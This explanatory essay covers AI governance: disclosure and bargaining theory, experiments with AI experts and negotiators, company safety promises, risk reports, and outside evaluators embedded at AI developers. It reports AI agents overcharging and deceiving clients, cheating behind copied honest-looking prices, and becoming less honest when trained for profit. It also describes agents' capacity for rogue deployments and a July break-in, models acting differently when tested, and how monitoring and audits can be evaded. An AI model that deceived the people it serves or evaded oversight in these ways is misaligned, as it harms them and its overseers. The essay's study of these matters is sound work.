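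If every sender stayed silent, the average number would be 3, so senders with a 4 or 5 should show it. The average among the rest would be 2, so a sender with a 3 should show it too. That leaves 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so a sender with a 2 should also show it. In theory, only senders with a 1 stay silent, and receivers should always guess 1 when they see nothing.

Senders in the experiment showed their good numbers and withheld their bad ones. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and on average they expected correctly. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, which laboratory players can get within the hour. The public rarely finds out what a developer chose not to publish, so there is little reason to expect it to become more suspicious of silence any faster.

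Binding a developer to a test in advance therefore helps the public when nobody can check the developer's claims, because the public learns something instead of nothing. It harms the public when the claims can be checked. Without commitment, the developer's silence would ideally reveal everything, but commitment lets the developer settle on a vaguer test. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested both cases in an experiment. Participants reacted to commitment in the directions the theory predicts, although not all of them behaved as predicted in detail.

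### When both sides have secrets

So far only the developer has had private information. But suppose a government wants to pay a developer to delay a release by six months. The developer knows what the delay would cost it, and the government knows how much the delay is worth to the public. Each has a reason to misstate its figure. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that under certain conditions this problem has no complete solution. The conditions are:

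- One seller and one buyer bargain over one item. Each knows what the item is worth to them, but knows only the range and likelihood of the other's value.
- The two values are independent, every value in each range is possible, and the ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure that a deal is worth making.
- Both sides care only about their average gain and can walk away after learning their own value.
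- No outsider puts money in.

Under these conditions, no procedure, whether haggling, sealed bids, arbitration or something not yet invented, can produce a deal every time the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

Suppose that a delay could cost the developer anywhere from $0 to $100 million and be worth anywhere from $0 to $100 million to the government, with every value equally likely. A deal would benefit both sides half the time. Even the best possible procedure produces a deal only when the government's value exceeds the developer's cost by at least $25 million. If the delay would cost the developer $40 million and be worth $60 million to the government, they fail to agree, although any price in between would leave both better off. They miss 44% of the worthwhile deals, but those deals offer the least gain, so the two sides still get 84% of the total possible benefit.

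A developer whose true cost of delay is $40 million is tempted to claim $55 million. To remove that temptation, a bargaining procedure must reward low-cost developers for admitting that their costs are low, and governments for admitting how much they want the delay. These rewards add up to more than the deals are worth, so the deals cannot fund them without an outside subsidy.

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't apply when both sides already know that some deal is worth making. It also doesn't cover the approval example, where the developer's secret is about how much harm the public would suffer. In their setting, learning the seller's secret wouldn't change what the item is worth to the buyer.

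### Disclosure with conditions attached

Myerson and Satterthwaite's negotiators can't prove what their values are. Even if they could, they might refuse, because proof often reveals too much. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries on the verge of war over a territory. Country 1 offers a split without knowing whether Country 2's army is strong or weak. If Country 2 rejects the offer, they fight. Country 2 could let inspectors in to verify its army's strength, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences, which Country 1 could then attack.

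A made-up example shows how this leads to war. The territory is worth 1, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Country 2 wins with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. A strong Country 2 therefore expects 0.6 from fighting and will accept nothing less, while a weak one will accept 0.2. If Country 1 thinks the chance that Country 2 is weak is more than one in three, it does better on average by offering 0.2 and risking war. A strong Country 2 then fights, and on average it gets 0.6, Country 1 gets 0.2, and the remaining 0.2 is lost in the fighting. Letting the inspectors in would at best raise the offer to 0.6, which is no better for Country 2 than war, and would expose its weak point.

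DiGiovanni and Clifton propose to fix this by making disclosure conditional. Each side hands its decisions to a device that can examine the other side's device. Country 2's device reveals the strength of its army only if Country 1's device is already bound to offer, say, 0.7 to a strong opponent and not to exploit the weak point. Both countries then do better than they would by fighting. If either side submits a different device, the other side's device reveals nothing and punishes that side.

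They prove that with such devices the parties can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each side at least what it could secure if the others punished it. This includes efficient outcomes, where nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. The proof avoids the obstacle that Myerson and Satterthwaite found because the devices check the private information, so there is no need to pay anyone to be honest. It doesn't show which of these outcomes the parties will choose, and they could still fail to agree on one.

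The devices could be computer programs that read and simulate each other. Such programs could loop forever, each waiting for the other's result. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this by having each program, with a small probability ε, cooperate without checking the other. A cheat can exploit this, but can gain at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff available to anyone, which is about 2% of that payoff when ε is 1%.

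With such a device, an AI developer might show its full safety records to a public body that could use them only to decide on approval, and could not pass the training methods to a competitor. An ordinary confidentiality agreement is a weak version of this, because it punishes a leak afterwards, whereas the device would make the leak impossible. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no present human institution or AI system has the abilities they assume. Each side would have to show that the program it shared really controls its behaviour, and sharing the program could give away the secret. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents might place copies of themselves in a sealed box, where the copies could inspect each other and report only what the agents had agreed to disclose.

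### Experiments with experts and clients

People often rely on better-informed sellers. A mechanic knows whether a car needs a new gearbox, but the customer may never find out whether the old one was fine. Economists call such services credence goods. In 2011 Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter published an experiment on them with 936 participants. In theory, these markets should work well if sellers are liable, meaning they must solve the customer's problem, or if customers can see which service they received. In the experiment, liability made a large difference, but letting customers see the service made little, as did letting sellers build a reputation. Competition lowered prices but didn't make the market more efficient when sellers weren't liable.

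*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) repeats the experiment with AI. Four experts compete for four clients. Each client is equally likely to have a big or a small problem and earns 10 if an expert solves it. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and fixes only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and fixes both. Clients see the experts' prices, then either commit to one expert or leave with 1.6. Without rules, an expert can provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one.

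Erlei first had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, play all eight roles. All the AI clients approached an expert when the experts were liable, and none did otherwise. The clients were mostly right to stay away, since an AI expert told to maximise its own payoff always gave the cheap treatment and charged the high price. Telling the experts to be fair or to maximise everyone's total income made them more honest, but no clients came, because the clients couldn't see the instruction.

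Human experts were more honest than the theory predicts. Only about 30% intended to cheat at least one client, and 66% of human clients approached a human expert even with no rules in place. When the experts were AIs instructed to be selfish, between 44% and 50% of human clients approached one. The table shows the income from markets with human clients as a share of the maximum possible.

| Rule | Human experts | Selfish AI experts |
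|---|---:|---:|
| None | 61% | 37–38% |
| Client can see which treatment was given | 65% | 39–43% |
| Expert must solve the problem | 84% | 83–84% |

Clients in the experiment could see which treatment they got but not whether it was the one they needed, so the second row is not evidence against checking AI developers' claims. An equivalent rule for AI would let the public confirm that a developer ran a safety test, but not that it was the right one.

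The same rule also produced a false signal. An expert who earns an equal margin on both treatments has no financial reason to choose the wrong one, so equal margins look like a sign of honesty. When Erlei gave the AI data from the human markets, it priced the treatments at 4 and 8, an equal margin of 2 on each. This attracted 67% of clients, about as many as human experts did. The AI then gave all of them the cheap treatment. Copying honest prices cost it nothing, so the prices weren't a credible signal.

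In a further experiment, human experts could hand their decisions to the AI and choose its objective. With no other rules, showing clients the chosen objective raised the share who approached an expert from 66% to 80%, and raised efficiency from 52% to 74%. Selfish objectives fell from 53% to 11% of choices, while objectives that maximised total income rose from 20% to 58%. This is encouraging for openness about what AI systems are built to do, but the clients knew the disclosure was true because the experimenter controlled it. Erlei notes that outside the laboratory, some regulation may be necessary to make such a disclosure credible.

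Liability worked well in both experiments partly because the experimenters enforced it perfectly, by removing the option to leave a problem unsolved. But a court can act only after the harm, and a company can't pay out more than it has. Suppose the developer in the approval example earns 10 from approval and owns only 5 that a court could take. Liability for the public's loss of 90 would not stop it from releasing an unsafe model.

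### AI agents as negotiators

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had AI agents haggle over groceries such as rice and tinned tuna. A buyer and a seller exchanged messages and offers for up to six rounds. In some trials both knew the highest price the buyer would pay and the lowest the seller would accept, and in others only one did. Five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba each played 320 trials. One of the five, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, also rated the agents' honesty, including its own, from 0 to 4, with 2 as neutral.

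When only one side knew both limits, that side scored between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty. The agents misled each other and withheld information, but rarely told outright lies. The informed side consistently got the smaller share of the gains, although in theory it should capture most of them. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both sides, for example, a seller who knew both limits got 29% of the available gains and the uninformed buyer got 70%. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed side opened with ambitious offers and the informed side gave way to them. These trials did not test Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, because a deal was always worth making and the agents almost always made one.

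Training can make an agent bargain better and less honestly, so the informed agents' poor results offer little reassurance. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with its profit from each deal as the reward. Training it as a buyer lowered the price by about 45% of the available gains, and training it as a seller raised the price by 35% to 47%, depending on the training method. Its honesty score fell by 0.35 as a buyer and by up to 0.72 as a seller, although nothing in the reward referred to deception. In one version, the average price was above the most the goods were worth to the buyer, so buyers lost money by trading. When the researchers trained a single model to play both roles against itself, it closed fewer deals, and in some conditions the two sides together lost up to 14% of the available gains.

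## Company promises and public risk reports

On 5 November 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the company planned to publish "in the coming weeks" its own analysis of how fast AI was progressing inside it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) printed the full statement. This is a statement of intent, because Anthropic set no exact deadline and loses little if the plan changes. A commitment is a promise that would hurt the company to break, which gives people who doubt its good will some reason to expect it to keep its word.

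Four questions help to tell a commitment from a statement of intent:

- Is the promise specific enough for an outsider to say whether the company kept it?
- Can an outsider see a breach?
- Who can enforce the promise?
- What does a breach cost the company?

A weak answer to one question can cancel strong answers to the others. For example, a billion-dollar fine won't deter a company from breaking a promise if no one could discover the breach.

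### The White House accord

September's accord has four layers of control: internal monitoring, an internal team that checks this monitoring, an outside auditor and a board committee. According to the text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, the monitoring must cover training as well as released models, with particular attention to hacking and biological and chemical threats. The board committee must be independent and make sure the company fixes any problems.

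Parts of this promise are specific, such as having a board committee for the purpose. But the controls only have to be "robust", and according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. Two companies could run very different tests and both keep the promise. A breach would also be hard to see because the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, so the public might learn of a failed audit only if someone published it.

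Nobody can enforce the accord in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, and it states no consequences for a company that ignores it. President Trump called it "morally binding". He might punish a company that annoyed him in other ways, but whether he did would depend on what he wanted at the time, not on whether the company had kept its word.

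The accord may still have had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that when OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November, it said the agreements supported its commitments under the accord. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI's chief executive had backed independent evaluators before the accord existed. The accord also says that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law. If Congress tries to do so, the companies will find it awkward to call the layers unworkable.

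### Safety frameworks that companies can rewrite

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and other developers followed with similar frameworks. These documents describe what a company will do as its models become more dangerous. In its first version, Anthropic sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3.

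That promise was specific, and outsiders could check it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not kept its 2023 promise. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define the capabilities that would call for ASL-4. But the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model was nearing those capabilities, which the current policy didn't include in detail. The main list of policy versions on Anthropic's website didn't mention that the company had removed the promise, although a linked document showing the edits did.

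A reporter could catch Anthropic dropping the promise because it was specific and its text was public. But only Anthropic could enforce it, and the company faced little consequence for dropping it beyond an embarrassing article.

Companies need to revise these frameworks. Anthropic wrote its first one before anybody had built the models it was meant to govern, and a rule that nobody can change may eventually require a useless test. But a company feels the most pressure to revise a promise when it becomes hard to keep, which is also when the public most needs the company to keep it.

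Anthropic has since adopted a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". On this reading, its most important parts are regular risk reports, a published roadmap for safety work, and points at which senior executives and the board can veto a big advance in capabilities.

### Fines in Illinois and the European Union

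Illinois has gone further by making some of these promises legally binding in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which became law in July 2026. The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. From 2028, these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

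The auditor must explain each way the developer departed from the Act. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the audit and send it to the state. It must also publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification. A company could still drop a promise like Anthropic's on ASL-4, but it would have to say so and give a reason.

The audits check companies against "their own standards", as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) puts it, which leaves a large gap. An auditor can catch a company that breaks its promises but not one that promised too little. The law could even reward vagueness, since a vaguer framework gives the auditor fewer violations to find. Illinois limits this by requiring each framework to cover certain topics, including the capability thresholds a company uses and the safeguards that go with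 them, but the company still chooses where to set the thresholds.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour. If skipping a safeguard let it release a profitable model even a day sooner, the fine alone probably wouldn't deter it.

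However, a bad audit could cost a company more than the fine. When California's SB 53 was still a bill, Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* suggested that published safety policies could help judges and juries decide what counts as "reasonable care". A documented failure to follow such a policy would help anyone suing the company. Developers have reason to take lawsuits seriously. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

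Article 101 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had this power since August 2026. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, which could easily exceed the profit from releasing a model earlier.

The EU's fines are large enough to hurt a company, but at least one of the duties behind them is less clear than Illinois's deadlines, which carry small fines. Developers can sign an EU code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, the code has them give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. A company and a regulator could argue for a long time about what is adequate.

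### Two versions of one risk report

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which the blog post *AI hallucinating misleading information* (2026) quotes as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by the time Anthropic reaches this threshold, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. Whether those precautions are due therefore depends on whether the speed-up is just below or just above two.

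On 14 August Anthropic published a risk report covering the period up to 15 July. It also wrote a private version, which it showed to the evaluator METR. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes both:

- The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".
- The private version gave a central estimate just below two and judged that this was more likely too high than too low. It then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

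METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement that research was not yet moving twice as fast matched its best guess, so it wasn't a lie. But the statement would have been equally true of a speed-up of 1.3, at which two years of progress takes about 18 months, or 1.97, at which it takes about 12. It also left out the doubt in Anthropic's private answer, which was closer to "probably not, but it could be". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the public claim as the company's belief.

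METR published its comparison on 5 November and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, and also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

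In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and said the threshold appeared to have been crossed. By then METR had studied data running into late October, so her assessment doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong in August.

McCandlish defended Anthropic's decision to redact much of METR's evidence, arguing that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a good reason to withhold a training method but a poor one for leaving out the sentence about plausibly exceeding two, which would have given a competitor very little to copy.

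Anthropic also controls the threshold. The contents of its *Risk Report* (2026) list an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. The update didn't necessarily loosen the threshold, but the same company set it, assessed how close it was to reaching it, and chose how to describe the result to the public.

### The case for voluntary reports

thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, began as a sceptic of company risk reports but changed position after reading Anthropic's 186-page August report, because the company had revealed a lot, some of it alarming, most of which no law required it to disclose. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low. It also admitted that for eleven months the filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons had not been running on contractors' chats. There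 were 133 million of these chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

The report also described "Model 2", an internal model that Anthropic has no plans to release. Illinois will require a transparency report when a developer deploys a new model, but this requirement could leave out models like Model 2 and the one behind the July break-in.

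Voluntary reports can also start sooner. Anthropic published reports in February and August 2026, while the first audits under Illinois law are due in 2028. Outside criticism has therefore started sooner too. METR reviewed the February report in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report's section on misaligned models in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review and did neither. The public knows about the gap between "not yet" and "plausible" only because Anthropic showed METR the private version and let it describe the difference.

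Voluntary reporting has a weakness: candour gets a company bad headlines. Nobody would have written an article about a competitor with the same broken filters and no risk report. Anthropic could respond by writing vaguer reports or by stopping, and no regulator could object. Even thezvi's favourable verdict depended on Anthropic not "silently omitting the worst of it", which readers of a voluntary report can't check.

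### How other industries managed bad news

Companies in other industries have had similar control over evidence about their own products. Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, draw on the history of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals to describe four practices that can keep risks out of view. Each has a possible counterpart in AI, although none of these examples proves an intention to mislead:

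- Companies influence what research takes place and how. An AI developer decides which dangers to test for, and may have no result to disclose if it never runs the test.
- They control who sees the results, inside the company and outside it. OpenAI's incident leaders in July did not know what an internal team had seen in May.
- They shape how far people believe the evidence. A company can cast doubt on a critic's reliability without answering the criticism.
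- They avoid or limit their recognition of a risk. "Not yet by a factor of 2" could be a mild case.

The comparison with tobacco is limited because the heads of AI companies talk publicly about catastrophe, and Amodei has asked for a slowdown. But a company can be frank about AI risk in general and still say nothing about the risks of a particular model, and shared safety decisions depend on those specific facts.

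Ezell and Bucknall list seven kinds of remedy, including moving risk assessment outside the company, limiting confidentiality, protecting people who report risks, and making some experiments compulsory. They also include expanding legal privilege, which keeps certain documents out of court. A company that fears having its own safety research used against it has a reason not to do the research. Privilege would remove that reason, but it might also hide the results from the people harmed. Compulsory experiments avoid this trade-off, as long as a regulator knows which experiments to require.

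### Employees as a source

Employees can know what a redacted report leaves out. In 2025, shortly after California's bill lost its audit requirement, Transformer warned that without audits, catching a company that broke its own safety policy would "depend almost entirely on someone inside choosing to speak up".

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that OpenAI gave him the reason only verbally, as "the way I communicated with METR", without details, and that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni said, in an account also reported in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that OpenAI had complained of too much contact with outside safety organisations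 and seemed to imply a leak of intellectual property. He denied leaking any. Korbak believed the real reason was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think.

OpenAI first said that the three researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). On 9 October, the day after the researchers published an open letter, the company added that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The researchers denied being the source of a news article about security concerns at OpenAI, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three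 researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026).

Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak's job was to give METR information, but OpenAI restricted what information could leave the company, so the same conversation might have been both part of the job and a breach of the rules. Outsiders can't judge this without knowing what Korbak told METR. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that OpenAI was no more specific about its reasons. Employers often keep such matters private, which sometimes protects the employee. But these employees had asked for an explanation in public, and their former colleagues still don't know what to avoid. Wang warned that anyone who works closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". If colleagues believe that, the dismissals will discourage contact with evaluators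 even if OpenAI had a good reason for them.

Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. That didn't happen, and METR was one of the four assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI in November. Even with these agreements, it is unclear whether staff will speak freely to the assessors.

State laws on advanced AI give employees uneven protection. New York's has no whistleblower provisions, California's has some, and Illinois' goes furthest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers in Illinois will have to run an anonymous internal reporting process, give employees monthly updates on their reports, and send quarterly summaries to officers and directors. Employees may also use a hotline run by the attorney general. The Act bars developers from retaliating against covered employees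 who disclose activities that violate the Act.

The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late for the three researchers. It might not have helped them anyway, because explaining to METR how a group of agents behaved isn't necessarily reporting a violation of the Act. A researcher who does so may have no protection if the company later decides that they disclosed too much.

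## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

An employee who tells outsiders about a safety problem may lose their job over it. An outside evaluator working inside the company can see much of the same evidence without depending on the company for a salary. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began admitting such evaluators, on very different terms.

### From testing a model to examining a company

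An evaluation, in the narrow sense, tests a model, for example by giving it 100 hacking tasks and counting how many it solves. An audit also examines the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as outsiders rigorously checking a developer's claims about safety and security, and comparing its systems and practices against relevant standards. To do this, auditors need deep and secure access to non-public information. A model can do well in every evaluation while its developer fails an audit, for example because the developer doesn't run its monitors during some of the tests.

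An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access to its systems and staff. Their work might range from running a few tests to auditing the whole company.

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three problems with this. A model may do its worst damage inside the company, long before release. Much of the risk depends on the company's controls and habits, which nobody can learn from the model alone. And a model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo, an AI safety lab, wanted to do embedded work itself, but the July break-in supports its case. OpenAI never meant to release the model responsible, so the model would never have had a pre-release test.

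Embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the company's decisions about it and talk to employees, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). They can still miss things, as OpenAI's own staff did in July.

### Four levels of assurance

A company can announce an independent audit whether it gave its auditors a summary or let them search its records. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such audits apart.

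| Level | What the auditors can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly a particular system, relying heavily on what the company tells them | The best of existing practice |
| AAL-2 | See more private information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted and cover the full range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
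| AAL-4 | Rule out any deception by the company that would matter to the result | Not yet feasible |

They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all "frontier" AI, meaning systems no more than a year behind the best.

If a developer claims that it monitors all its internal agents, an AAL-1 auditor might have to accept the company's description of where the monitors run. An AAL-2 auditor might also read the monitoring records and question the engineers. But someone could have altered those records or omitted some, and only an AAL-4 audit could rule that out. Nobody can yet carry out an AAL-4 audit, so every audit of an AI developer still depends partly on the developer's honesty.

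Even a thorough audit goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically once those stop being true. This would help with hidden actions, such as switching off a monitor after the inspector has left. They also want auditors to choose their own measures, which would stop a developer from writing itself a lenient test. (Several of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would all have more to do if auditing spread.)

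### What the evaluators agreed to

METR and the other evaluators work inside these companies under contracts, each with its own terms. Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to Reuters reporting carried in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The fear has some basis, since METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target.

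METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which private facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security measures.

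METR sent the companies a draft of the public report a week before publication, but they had no right to approve it. In some earlier arrangements, METR had needed their approval. However, a company could leave the exercise silently at any point before it approved the use of its private information.

Readers would therefore not have heard about a fifth company that joined, saw an alarming private report and left. If companies tend to leave when the findings are bad, a public report on those that remain will make the industry look safer than it is, even if the report is entirely accurate. There is no sign that this happened, and METR's conclusion about the four companies was unflattering. Without the exit clause, some of the four might never have joined.

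METR was open about other compromises. It offered the silent exit partly to keep good working relationships with the companies, and it was slow to dispute redactions for the same reason. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but a customer or legislator might have wanted those comparisons.

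Access is also of little use without time. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate on site, according to the magazine Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. They had two days at first and six in total. There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

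Anthropic went further in October. Under Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR gets "employee-like access". The team has six members, with office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. NDTV describes this as the top of three tiers:

- In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
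- In the middle tier, evaluators get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, and they can challenge the redactions in public.
- In the top tier, evaluators get employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those in the middle tier.

Even the top tier excludes customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture (the model's design). Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work for other companies could leak the architecture, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but Anthropic says it will generally try to share the architecture when the stakes justify it. METR keeps the team's work secret even from METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic but prevents most of METR from checking the team's conclusions.

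OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access on 12 September. On 16 November the company announced pilots with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safety controls. It has a team of six, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. It has also agreed, provisionally, to assess OpenAI's monitors.
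- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them, as ITPro reported.

Apollo and Transluce both published some of their terms. The table compares these with METR's two arrangements, and a dash marks a gap in the comparison.

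| Term | METR at four companies | METR at Anthropic, top tier | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Best internal models and private data on AI use | Most internal systems | Selected models and data, for agreed claims and periods | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Choice of the evaluator's staff | – | – | – | OpenAI approves each person |
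| Payment | None | None | – | None; OpenAI covers computing and workspace |
| Interviews | – | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Employees OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers OpenAI has approved |
| Redaction | Any private information about the company | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other private information |
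| Right to publish | Yes, but companies can leave silently | Yes | Yes, with limits on what employees say | Yes, but nothing about internal-only models |

Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's account of the terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's (2026) blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A rule like this makes sense because employees can be mistaken. But if an engineer told Apollo that a team had ignored a warning that nobody wrote down, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI confirmed it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and how the refusal limited its conclusions, which would at least make refusing awkward.

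The restriction on Transluce looks more serious. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce's staff can study at least one internal-only model but can't publish results about it. The model that did most of the damage in July was internal-only. Under these terms, Transluce could have found the problem in that model, and the public would still have read only about released models.

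### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, shows what outsiders can learn with more time. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That comes to roughly 140 working days, compared with at most 18 on site for the three people who investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

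METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, and compared how fast the scores had risen before and after October 2025.

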